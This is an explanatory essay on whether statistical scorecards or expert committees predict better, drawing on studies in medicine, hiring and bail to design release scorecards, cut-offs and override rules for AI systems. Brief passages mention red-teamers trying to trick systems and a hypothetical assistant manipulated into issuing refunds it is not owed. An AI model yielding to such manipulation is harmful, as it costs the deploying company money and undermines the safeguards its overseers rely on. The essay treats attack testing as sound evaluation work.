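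Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and nearly 320,000 judgments. Predictability averaged .79, match .81, consistency .80 and unmodelled knowledge only .05. The validity of people's judgments averaged .55.

That last figure somewhat understates experts' results, because most of the tasks were laboratory exercises and many participants were novices. C averaged .17 in tasks with experts, compared with .03 for novices. A C of .17 would raise the manager's validity to .46, just short of the clerk's. An experienced manager can therefore know things that the four marks leave out and still predict no better than a clerk, because the manager's inconsistency cancels the advantage.

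After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices, but their weights were no closer to the best ones and their overall validity was about the same.

### Models of experts

A model of the manager applies the same weights every time, so it has a consistency of 1 and no unmodelled knowledge. Its validity is G × Rₑ, which is .47 in the example. It predicts better than the person it copies when removing the person's inconsistency improves accuracy more than discarding their unmodelled knowledge reduces it. The models did better in all five of Dawes's comparisons. Across the 259 tasks, the models averaged a validity of .64, compared with .55 for the people, although a proper test would have tried the models on new cases.

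The advantage is less certain for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, excluding studies in which people could learn from feedback. Models did better than people on 42 of the tasks, by .07 on average. The gap was .12 for novices and .03 for experts (95% confidence interval −.07 to .10). Kaufmann and Wittmann don't think this establishes a real difference between experts and novices. They also found a much larger overall advantage, .23, in a subset of the studies after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. But a company has to work with imperfect measures, so a committee of experienced people should probably expect a gain closer to .03.

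A model of an expert's judgments also keeps the expert's bad weights. In one of the studies, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated a set of features and judged the overall severity. According to lecture notes by Vrieze (2016), in *Clinstix*, the severity judgments had no association with how long the patients lived, but the feature ratings contained information that a formula fitted to survival could use. The pathologists had rated the right features but weighted them badly, and models of their judgments did no better than they did, by Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures.

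A company without outcome data has little reason to model its release committee, even though it could do so using only the committee's past verdicts. Equal weights don't require those verdicts, and they did better than such models throughout Dawes's table.

### Comparisons in health, hiring and admissions

The lens model explains how experts can lose to a formula, and *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) shows how often they do. It pooled 136 studies that predicted human health and behaviour, and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. By Vrieze's count, the two were about even in 65 studies, the formula did better in 63 and the clinician did better in 8. The clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference,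 but they did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. Across 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, they found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that in a narrower set of 48 predictions, 52% favoured statistics, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured the clinician. The two meta-analyses cover overlapping fields and years and probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

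Hiring and university admissions are closer to a release decision, because someone must accept or reject a candidate based on several test results. Kuncel and colleagues found 25 samples in 17 studies that compared a formula with experts who had at least the same information. The table gives average validities.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion | .42 | .36 |
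| Results in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations well, and many had seen more of the applicant's record than the formula used. For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants and combines the evidence by judgment instead of by formula loses about a quarter of the extra good hires that its tests could bring.

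Many of these formulas had fitted weights, and their advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, including promotion, under the strictest correction for overfitting. Equal weights aren't fitted, so they don't need this correction. An equally weighted sum or average outperformed expert judgment in all eight comparisons that used one, by .07 to .17. Some of these comparisons share the same candidates, but they are the best evidence in this literature for the kind of scorecard an AI developer could build.

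The evidence for the tie in the last row of the table is much weaker than the evidence for the other results. It comes from three studies, and the experts' average correlation is based on 161 students. In one study, faculty ratings of 38 students correlated .74 with later achievement. Without that study, the experts' average falls to about .38.

### Doctors and diagnostic rules

Doctors have done considerably better against formulas than personnel managers have. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, sore throats and broken ankles. Each study applied a statistical rule and a doctor's judgment to the same patients and checked both against an objective test. The review excluded studies that tested a rule on the population it was derived from, which removes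 one of the unfair advantages formulas had in the older literature.

In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed about the same proportion of cases among the patients they declared healthy, and in 9 of those 36 the rule declared more patients healthy. The rule missed a larger proportion in 8 comparisons and a smaller proportion in only 2. In both of those 2, it also sent more healthy people for further tests or treatment.

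Sanders and colleagues think that rules and doctors differed mostly in the threshold they used. A rule for blood clots that sends 60 of every 100 patients for a scan will tend to miss fewer clots than a doctor who sends 40, even if both rank the patients equally well. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan. Many of the comparisons therefore reflect differences in caution as much as differences in skill.

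The evidence is also poor. Of the 31 studies, 27 had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two of the four points checked. Some flaws favoured the rules, for example when researchers may have known a patient's diagnosis before applying the rule. Others favoured the doctors, as in a study of ankle injuries where doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so they could say "no fracture" at little risk. In a French randomised trial, where the decision had consequences, doctors working without the rule sent 99.6% of patients for an X-ray, compared with 79% under the rule. A release committee might likewise give different answers in a forecasting exercise and on the day of a launch.

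Results are similar for prognosis, where clinicians predict a future outcome. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies and found a median AUC of .73 for statistical models and .71 for clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the model and 35 favoured the clinician. Only four studies compared calibration, and the models did better in those. So clinicians ranked patients about as well as the models did but were worse at estimating probabilities, which would matter to a company that wants to release a system only if the chance of a serious incident is below, say, 2%. However, 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

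### Do doctors have extra information?

The doctors may have done better than the rule because they had more information. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey and frightened, while the rule uses only a few recorded facts. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* points out that doctors in an emergency department know the patient's history and pick up cues in person. But one of the models in that study used laboratory results that the doctors hadn't seen, and the researchers suggest this as a reason it performed better.

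The lens model studies offer some support for the explanation. In tasks with more than three indicators, people's judgments had an average validity of .62 when they found or inferred the indicators themselves and .46 when the experimenter supplied them. Unmodelled knowledge was also higher when people gathered their own information, at .13 against .03 across all tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges used information missing from the investigators' equations. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, clinicians predicted better than the formula in 8 studies, and in those studies they consistently had more information than it did.

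However, clinicians also often had more information in studies where they predicted worse than formulas. Grove and colleagues found that formulas kept their advantage whatever kind of data went into the prediction, and that interviews widened it. In Kuncel and colleagues' analysis, experts often had more information than the formula used and still predicted worse. Extra information seems to help when it bears strongly on the outcome and the expert can interpret it reliably, which is probably truer of a patient's breathing than of an applicant's charm.

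None of these reviews isolates the effect of extra information. A researcher could do so by having the same doctors judge some patients in person and others from the rule's data alone. Until enough such studies exist, extra information is a plausible partial explanation, alongside different thresholds and weak study designs. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* found that early-warning scores did not clearly outperform expert judgment. It suggests studying the patients on whom the two disagree, which would be a good way to learn what the experts know.

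A release committee could run its own version of this test. If members write down what they know that the scorecard leaves out, the company can check later whether those notes predicted anything and turn the useful ones into indicators.

### When a formula can't lose

Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition when the question has a short list of possible answers, the expert and the formula use the same recorded data, predictions are scored by their average success over many cases, and future cases resemble past ones.

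If several cases have identical data, anyone who uses only the data has to make the same prediction for all of them. The best prediction then depends only on a statistic, the frequency of the outcome among those cases.

Suppose forty releases all had marks of 4, 5, 3 and 1, and four of them led to a serious incident. Forecasters give a probability p of an incident, and each is scored by the squared difference between p and what happened, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. (This is the Brier score, for which lower is better.) The average score is:

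**.1 × (1 − p)² + .9 × p² = (p − .1)² + .09**

A committee that can't tell the bad releases from the good ones can score no lower than .09, and only by saying 10% every time. If it scores lower, it must be telling some of them apart using information that the marks don't record.

The proof assumes that the expert and the rule have the same data, so it leaves out the additional information that experts say they contribute. The medical reviews don't contradict it, because a doctor at the bedside doesn't have the same data as the rule. Recht makes a related objection, calling the comparison "a rigged game" because a method that works with averages will win once everyone agrees to score by averages.

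The proof also concerns the best possible rule, worked out with all the outcomes known. Four marks from 1 to 5 can form 625 combinations, and a company with ten major releases a year will rarely see the same one twice. It can't look up how often each outcome followed each combination, so it adds the marks instead. The proof doesn't guarantee that the total is a good substitute, and experts can beat a bad scorecard.

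Like Meehl, Recht leaves open-ended questions to experts. A scorecard suits a question like whether an assistant will draw more than a hundred serious complaints in three months, but not one like what could go wrong that hasn't been tested. A release committee probably has more to contribute to the open-ended question than to predicting the number of complaints. Recht also points out that doctors and judges consider benefits that the scoring ignores. A committee may likewise have good reasons, unrelated to complaints, to hold back a system.

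### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when an expert should overrule a formula. A table based on past behaviour shows a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday should ignore the table.

Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice exceptions that a formula misses. But he argued that we can count how often they are right when they claim to have noticed one, and that if they still do worse than the formula, we should ignore them. According to Vrieze's notes, clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula do worse than the formula alone, because they see exceptions too often.

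It is hard to improve on a scorecard by overriding it. Suppose a card that can only approve or refuse is right on 80 releases in 100. An override is right only when the card is wrong, so overrides raise the number of correct decisions only if the card is wrong on more than half of the releases the committee picks, although it is wrong on only a fifth of releases overall. The requirement is much lower when an override guards against a mistake far worse than the one it risks. If a harmful release is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the company should hold a system back when the chance of harm exceeds one in eleven.

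A real broken-leg case is rare, almost decisive, and easy for other people to verify. For an AI system, it might be that the test questions were in the training data, or that someone decided late to give the assistant access to customers' accounts. A tester's sense that a system is somehow off is harder to judge. Some of OpenAI's testers reported this feeling before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. It could reflect something real that no indicator measures. Meehl would say to record such feelings and check later whether they were right.

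That will take a release committee a long time. If it overrides its card twice a year, it will have ten overrides after five years. Even if seven proved right, chance could still reasonably explain it, because a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten throws 17% of the time. Overrides that hold a system back also leave no outcome to check, which is a problem in research on judges' bail decisions too. For the first several years, a company will have to judge overrides mainly by their reasons. It could accept an override only if the committee names a specific fact that isn't on the card and that someone else can check.

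### When to trust intuition

Meijer and colleagues cite conditions for reliable intuition from a 2009 paper by Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgment, and Klein, who had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and people must have had enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those regularities. Nurses who sense that a premature baby is developing an infection can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions.

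Weather forecasting meets the conditions unusually well, because forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, four forecasters (two of them students) predicted temperatures and rainfall. Models of the forecasters were no more accurate than the forecasters themselves in any of the four tasks.

In the lens model studies, people's validity rose by .18 over an average of about 100 practice trials, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each case helped them improve. People's weights and consistency improved more when someone told them how the indicators related to the outcome. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, so they are weak evidence of what a nurse learns in ten years on a ward. Still, a release committee would probably learn more from a table showing which test results correlated with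 complaints than from a pile of incident reports.

The committee meets neither condition well, because it sees few systems, they change quickly, and it hears little about how they turned out. Some of its advisers are in a better position. A red-teamer sees within seconds whether an attempt to trick a system worked, and may make hundreds of attempts in a week. A red-teamer's sense that a system will fail under a certain kind of pressure therefore deserves more trust than the same person's forecast of complaints over the next three months. This is an inference from the two conditions, but a company could test it fairly easily.

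AI experts did poorly in one direct test of their intuition. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues showed researchers pairs of research ideas and asked which one had performed better on a set of benchmarks. In language processing, the experts picked the right idea 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while a language model trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. Comparing two research ideas differs from deciding whether a finished system is safe to release, but both require people to predict how an AI system will perform.

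### People and algorithms together

Most organisations would rather combine a scorecard with a committee than choose between them. The largest review of such combinations, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in 2024, covered 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and the results were better for creating content. The combination outperformed both people and the algorithm when people were the better of the two, but did worse than the algorithm alone when the algorithm was better.

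Psychologists had seen this much earlier, with the 861 patients in Dawes's table. Lewis Goldberg devised a rule that added three of the personality scores and subtracted two. Vrieze reports that the rule beat all 29 psychologists, even after they had practised extensively and even when they could see its answer.

The medical evidence is thinner and more mixed. Sanders and colleagues found five comparisons between a rule alone and doctors who could use the rule and overrule it. The rule alone missed more diagnoses in two comparisons and a similar number in the other three. In two of those three, it also cleared more patients. Trials that randomly assign patients to care with or without a rule are more useful. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 such trials, but most had a high or uncertain risk of bias on several points, and the main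 outcome was usually a treatment decision rather than the patient's health.

How a company combines the two makes a difference, and the lens model shows why. If the committee sees the total and then decides, all its inconsistency goes into the final verdict. If it instead gives a rating that goes into the formula as a fifth indicator, the formula can use whatever the committee knows and give little weight to the rest. With the best weights, the squared validity becomes:

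**Rₑ² + C² × (1 − Rₑ²)**

For the assistant's card, with a predictability of .548 and the experts' average C of .17, adding the committee's overall impression to the formula raises its validity from .548 to .566. Even a committee with an exceptional C of .3 would raise it only to .60. The committee deciding alone, with the weights and consistency of the manager in the example, would have a validity of .46. These small gains help explain why adding an overall impression to a formula generally makes little difference, as Meijer and colleagues reported.

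The gains also depend on the company knowing how much weight to give the rating, which it doesn't know when it has few past releases. A committee that has already seen the scorecard total will also tend to repeat it, which counts the same evidence twice, so the members should write down their ratings separately before anyone adds up the marks.

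## How a score becomes an approval or a refusal

Before the clerk could add up the assistant's marks, someone had to decide what earned a 3 and what total was high enough for release. People who agree on every weight can still reach different verdicts if they make those two choices differently.

### From test results to points

The company first chooses its indicators and decides which direction is good for each. It then divides each indicator's range into bands and gives every band a mark. Its table for made-up facts might look like this:

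| Answers with a made-up fact | Mark |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 5 |
| 1% to under 2% | 4 |
| 2% to under 5% | 3 |
| 5% to under 10% | 2 |
| 10% or more | 1 |

If the assistant made up facts in 3% of its answers, it gets a mark of 3. It would get the same mark at 4.9%, and a 4 at 1.9%. Grouping rates into bands loses some information, but it lets anyone check the marks by hand.

When bands are narrow, chance can also change a system's score. Suppose a system's true rate is 2%, right on the boundary between a 3 and a 4. On a test of 500 answers, the measured rate will typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points, so the system is about equally likely to get either score. With 5,000 answers, the typical error falls to 0.2 percentage points.

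A company with many past systems can set the boundaries so that each band holds about the same number of systems. Otherwise experts have to choose the boundaries, and they should do it early, because someone who badly wants a release can find a reason to move a boundary from 5% to 6%. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a framework for judging software that reads invoices and bank statements, Lonkar (2026) says all weights, tolerances and limits should be fixed before anyone looks at the test results.

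The company also needs a rule for missing results. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested AI agents that answer business questions from a company's database. They marked each check as yes, partial, no or unknown, left the unknowns out of the average, and reported separately how many checks had a verdict. When missing results are left out of an average, a developer could score higher by skipping a test it expects to fail, while in a plain sum a missing result adds nothing and so counts as worse than the lowest mark. The company can avoid both problems by requiring a result on every important indicator.

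### Select, regress and round

A company with enough past cases can use them to select the indicators and set the points. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this that needs only free software. The method uses yes-or-no features, such as "aged 18 to 20", so the result is a checklist with points.

1. **Select.** Start with no features and keep adding the one that most improves the fit to past cases, up to a limit such as five.
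2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on those features alone. Jung and colleagues use the lasso, a version that shrinks the weights and can drop a weak feature altogether.
3. **Round.** Rescale the weights so that the largest has a chosen size M, and round each one to a whole number.

If β is a feature's weight in the regression:

**Points = round(M × β / largest β, ignoring signs)**

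Suppose the regression gives weights of 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.3. With M = 3, the points are 3, 2, 1 and −1. With M = 1, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which is a unit-weighted card without the two weakest features.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 21 public datasets, including ones for detecting heart disease and telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Rules with at most five features and points from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 87% on cases not used to fit them. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, reached 92% using every feature, about 20 on average. The simple rules did about as well as ordinary logistic regression on all the features. They also classified 86% of cases correctly, the same share as a method that needs much more computation, which searches for the best whole-number points and had up to six hours of computing time per rule.

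Rounding lowered the AUC by less than one percentage point, so most of the gap between 87% and 92% is probably because the forests can represent combinations of features. All the additive models did badly on one dataset of chess endgames, presumably because a piece's position matters only in relation to the other pieces.

There is a mathematical reason why simplifying costs so little. If we treat the dropped features and the rounding as random noise added to a full model's score, and the scores of good and bad cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, then:

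**AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ))**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each group. Across the 21 datasets, γ averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 90% to about 88%.

An AI developer can't apply this result directly. The smallest dataset had 178 complete cases, and Jung and colleagues say it is unclear how well simple rules would work with little data. A company with only a few past releases can keep the bands and whole-number points but has to leave out the regression.

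### A bail rule with two questions

Jung and colleagues studied the decision US judges make soon after an arrest to either release the defendant on a promise to return to court or set bail, which many defendants can't pay. The data covered 165,000 non-violent cases from one large city's prosecutor between 2010 and 2015.

The method first produced a rule with five features, including unstable housing, which added three points, and the type of defence lawyer. Jung and colleagues thought people could reasonably object to some of these features, since a penalty for unstable housing could harm poorer defendants even if unstable housing predicts missed court dates. After talking to the prosecutors, they kept only age and past missed court dates. Defendants get 0 to 3 points for each and are released if their total is 3 or less.

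| Age | No missed dates | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3, release | 5, bail | 6, bail |
| 21–30 | 2, release | 4, bail | 5, bail |
| 31–50 | 1, release | 3, release | 4, bail |
| 51 and over | 0, release | 2, release | 3, release |

The judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would have released 79%, with 13.0% missing a date. Models that used all 64 available features did hardly any better. The judges did worse partly because they disagreed so much. Some released more than 90% of the people before them, and others released about half.

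No court used the rule, so these figures are estimates. The release figure is fairly reliable, because anyone can apply the rule to old case files and count how many people it would release. The figure for missed court dates depends on what people the judges did not release would have done if released.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

We see the outcome only for the action that someone took, which statisticians call the problem of *selective labels*. If a judge set bail for a defendant who stayed in jail until trial, the file can't show whether he would have returned to court if released without bail.

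When the judge had done what the rule recommends, Jung and colleagues used the real outcome. Otherwise, they used a regression to estimate the outcome from similar defendants. That works only if the judges knew nothing important that the file leaves out. If a judge set bail because a man said he was leaving town, released men with similar files are a poor guide to what that man would have done if released.

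Jung and colleagues checked this estimate in two ways. First, they repeated it for each judge separately, and the rate of missed dates stayed at about 12% to 14%. This included judges who had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of their cases, for whom the estimate rests mostly on real outcomes. Second, they assumed a hidden trait that doubled the odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. This typically moved the estimate by half a percentage point, and a trait that tripled the odds moved it by about one point.

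The main claim holds up well under these checks. The courts could probably have released many more people with about the same rate of missed dates. The improvement from 13.3% to 13.0% is much less certain, because a modest hidden trait would shift the rate by more than that.

AI developers have a worse version of this problem than courts do. When a company refuses to release a system, it never learns whether the refusal was right. Court records at least include similar people whom different judges treated differently, but a company usually has one committee and a small number of systems. Suppose it has considered 40 systems and released 30, three of which caused incidents. Anywhere from none to all ten of the refused systems might have caused incidents if released, so the rate for all 40 lies between 7.5% and 32.5%. The company can't narrow that range from its own records without further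 assumptions.

Cut-offs could also become ever stricter, because a company doesn't find out whether the systems it refused would have been safe to release. It has a reason to raise the pass mark after each bad release, but doesn't see the needless refusals that would be a reason to lower it. The company could learn a little more by choosing at random between full and restricted release for systems close to the cut-off, though it would need many such systems.

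### Setting the cut-off from costs

US bank examiners accept that lenders will choose different cut-off scores. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), each bank sets its own to suit its appetite for risk. A company can start to work out its own appetite for risk by estimating what it would gain from a right approval and lose from a wrong one.

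Let p be the probability that a system causes harm if released, B the benefit of a harmless release, and L the loss from a harmful one. Holding the system back counts as zero. Approval then has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, which is above zero when:

**p < B / (B + L)**

If the benefit of a harmless release (B) is 1 and the loss from a harmful one (L) is 19, the company should approve when the chance of harm is below 5%. If L is 99, the limit is 1%. The limit depends only on the ratio of L to B, so the company doesn't have to put a price on either. It can ask how many harmless releases it would give up to prevent one harmful one.

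The bail rule implies a ratio of this kind, although nobody derived it from the harm each error does. Among released defendants with 3 points, about 20% missed a court date. Releasing defendants with that score makes sense only if a missed date is at most about four times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail.

Adding restricted release as an option requires a second cut-off. Suppose restrictions preserve half the benefit of full release and reduce the loss to a fifth, so that B is 0.5 and L is 3.8. Restricted release is then better than holding the system back when p is below 11.6%, and full release is better than restricted release when p is below 3.2%. Systems with p between 3.2% and 11.6% should therefore be released with restrictions.

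The company can also run another check before it decides. Lonkar works out when to send a machine's reading of a document to a human reviewer, and the same reasoning applies to a release. If a check lowers the chance of harm from p to r but causes a loss of c, it is better than immediate release when p is above r + c / (B + L). If B is 1 and L is 19, a security review that causes a loss of 0.5 through delay and leaves a 1% chance of harm is worthwhile when p is above 3.5%.

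All of these rules need a probability, but the card produces only a total. Jung and colleagues convert totals to probabilities by counting how often the outcome followed each total in past cases. On their 21 datasets, the probabilities from five-feature rules differed from a full model's by about six percentage points on average. An error of that size matters little near a cut-off of 50%, but it could be larger than a cut-off of 5%. However, the outcomes in those datasets were all fairly common, and errors may be smaller for rare ones.

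A company with few releases can't count this way. If every system that scored 15 or more has been harmless so far, the failure rate could still be substantial. Lonkar gives the standard formula: after n independent cases with no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 harmless releases in a row, which is about six years at ten releases a year, even if every release scores 15 or more. Getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. Successive versions of one assistant are not fully independent, so the true requirement is higher. Until the company has enough releases, a pass mark of 15 is the experts' guess at which score corresponds to a 5% risk.

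People can also disagree about whose benefits and losses count. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give an invented example in which a hospital considers using AI to help radiologists find cancer. Better diagnoses raise the expected value from 0.18 to 0.40. But when the AI leads a doctor to miss a cancer she would have found alone, reviews usually uncover the mistake and the hospital gets the blame. Hardly anyone notices when a doctor finds a cancer only because of the AI. Including blame and credit lowers the value to the hospital to 0.15, so it would do better to refuse the tool, even though the tool helps its patients.

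A company selling an assistant could have the opposite bias, because it collects the revenue while its users bear much of the harm. If it counts only its own losses, L will be too small and the cut-off too lenient.

### When harm is rare

Suppose an app store reviews 1,000 assistants that other companies built, and 20 of them would cause harm. Its scorecard flags most of the harmful assistants and a tenth of the harmless ones.

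| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are right. Developers whose harmless products the store refused would have good reason to complain, and reviewers might start to ignore the flags.

If releasing a good assistant gains 1 and releasing a bad one loses 19, the store should still hold back every flagged assistant, because 14% of them are bad and the limit is 5%. Releasing all 1,000 assistants would be worth 980 − 380 = 600, while releasing only the 886 without a flag would be worth 882 − 76 = 806. Holding back the flagged assistants therefore gains the store 206, even though six out of seven of those refusals are mistakes.

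If instead only 2 of the 1,000 assistants are harmful and the card is just as good at telling them apart, it will flag about 100 harmless assistants and, on average, 1.6 harmful ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. The losses from holding back everything flagged would now outweigh the benefits, and the store should use the flags to decide which assistants to test further. The card's AUC is the same in both cases because AUC doesn't depend on how common harm is. A high AUC alone therefore can't show that a company should refuse the systems its card flags.

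Some automatic methods choose a cut-off without considering how bad each kind of error is. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, present AgentScore, a program that uses a language model to propose items for medical checklists and then tests them on patient data. It picks the cut-off that maximises the share of bad cases caught minus the share of good cases wrongly flagged. In theory this means flagging every case whose risk is above average. If the same rule were applied to AI systems and 2% of them were harmful, it would flag any system with a risk above 2%. That would be right only if releasing a harmful system were 49 times as bad as releasing a harmless one is good.

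### Sums and gates

Adding up the scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a card has six indicators, each scored from 0 to 2, and a pass mark of 9. A system that scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 passes with a total of 10. If the zero is for resisting tricks and the system can issue refunds, customers may trick it into giving them refunds they aren't owed.

Lonkar proves that any weighted average with at least two indicators can have this problem. With six equal weights, a system that scores 100% on five indicators and 0% on the sixth averages 83%, so it ranks above a system that scores 80% on all six.

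Raising the pass mark to 11 would stop the system with the zero, but it would also stop one with marks of 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which may be acceptable. A gate is more precise, because the company can keep the pass mark at 9 and refuse any system with a zero for resisting tricks. In Lonkar's version, a system passes only if its total is high enough and the upper confidence limit on each critical error rate is below a preset maximum. If 100 attacks all fail, the upper limit is still about 3%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 attacks without a success. Automated testing can run that many, although small variations on one trick shouldn't count as separate attacks.

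A sum is a reasonable predictor when a serious incident requires several weaknesses together. If one weakness is enough to cause an incident, a gate fits better because good marks elsewhere don't help.

Too many gates, however, can stop good systems. If measurement error gives a good system a 5% chance of failing each gate, and the errors are independent, six gates will stop 26% of good systems. It is probably best to reserve gates for the few weaknesses that could cause serious harm on their own and to leave everything else in the sum.

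A sum can also contain an unstated gate. One AgentScore checklist predicts which people with cystic fibrosis are at high risk of dying. It has four items worth a point each, and two points mean high risk. One item is lung function at or below 50% of the expected value, and another is lung function at or below 30%. Anyone at or below 30% gets both points and is rated high risk, whatever the other answers are. That may be medically sensible, but designers should check their scorecards for such combinations and make sure they intended them.

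Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, scores AI output in investment banking from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and traceable evidence. For high-stakes work, Ahuja recommends requiring both an average of at least 4.0 and no score below 3. In a test on company profiles, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 4.00 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.05, but both failed because they scored 2.67 for usefulness to someone making a decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met both requirements.

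Those averages used equal weights. Ahuja also suggests a set of weights for this type of task, and with them Opus 4.7 gets 3.98 and misses the pass mark too.

### Overriding the card

Even with a well-designed scorecard, someone will eventually want to override the result. Overrides often make predictions worse, so the company needs rules for when people may make them and a record of how they turn out. Lenders have the most developed rules. Under the European Union's capital requirements, as quoted by the European Banking Authority (EBA), a bank must document when human judgment may override a rating and who may approve the override. It must also analyse how loans with overridden ratings perform, including the results for each person who made overrides.

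Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) sets out three ways a lender's staff may use judgment. They may rate qualities that the model takes as inputs, correct an input, or change the final result. For the customer-service assistant, a red-teamer might rate its resistance to tricks, and the committee might lower its accuracy mark after learning that the test questions were in the training data. The committee might also hold the assistant back without changing any of its marks.

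Correcting an input is usually better than changing the verdict, because the committee has to say which measurement was wrong and the total is still calculated by the rule. But corrections are also easier to abuse, since a tester who knows that a system has 14 points and needs 15 may start to see a 3 as a 4. The company can reduce this risk by logging every change that anyone makes to a mark after seeing the total. It should also log as an override any change to the cut-off that someone proposes after seeing the results.

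According to Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, lenders should monitor how often staff override a model and improve the model if overrides are frequent. They should also compare the model's accuracy before and after overrides, and act if the overrides have significantly reduced it. An AI developer could do the same with a short log. Each entry would give the total score, the scorecard's recommendation, the final decision, the fact used to justify the change, the person who approved it and a forecast of the outcome.

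Human reviewers need checking as well. Lonkar suggests counting how often they correct a machine's error, let one through, change a correct output, or leave a case unresolved. A release committee can check its overrides this way only for systems it released despite a failing score, but those are the overrides that could do the most damage.

Gates need a stricter rule than totals do. If the committee can waive a gate whenever the rest of the card looks good, strengths can again make up for weaknesses, as they do in a total. The company could let someone outside the product team decide on any waiver.

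### Scorecards proposed for AI systems

The 2026 frameworks by Ahuja, Lonkar, and Kolli and colleagues are all meant to help people decide how far to rely on an AI system. None of the three papers compares its scores with what happened after deployment. Lonkar's paper is theoretical and has no data.

Ahuja tested four models on five banking tasks, with other language models as judges. The main judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested. Ahuja repeated the scoring with three more judges, and all four ranked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B last but disagreed on which model came first. GPT-5.5's scores averaged about 0.7 points lower than Sonnet's, and Ahuja warns readers to compare scores only when they come from the same judge. A fixed pass mark of 4.0 is hard to reconcile with that warning, because a system could pass or fail depending on which model judges it. The samples are also small.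 Every average for the company profiles is a multiple of one third, which suggests that each covers only three documents.

Ahuja proposes recording whether human reviewers accept or reject real outputs and then fitting the weights to those decisions. This would be a clear improvement, but the card would then predict reviewers' opinions, so it would miss any kind of error that they overlook.

Kolli and colleagues call their method a decision framework rather than a validated release policy, and want experts to calibrate any threshold before it can block a deployment. They ran 50 questions three times on each of two versions of an agent. The weaker version refused early in 73% of runs, and the stronger version never did. But on 41 of the 50 questions, the stronger version changed which tables it used or how it interpreted the query from one run to the next. In 30 runs on finance questions,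 it always gave a complete and plausible answer, but it used the wrong source table in 15 and skipped a required analysis step in 27.

These results are a good reason to test a system several times and to score how it reached an answer as well as the answer itself. A company can't use them to work out how many bad business decisions would follow from a given score.

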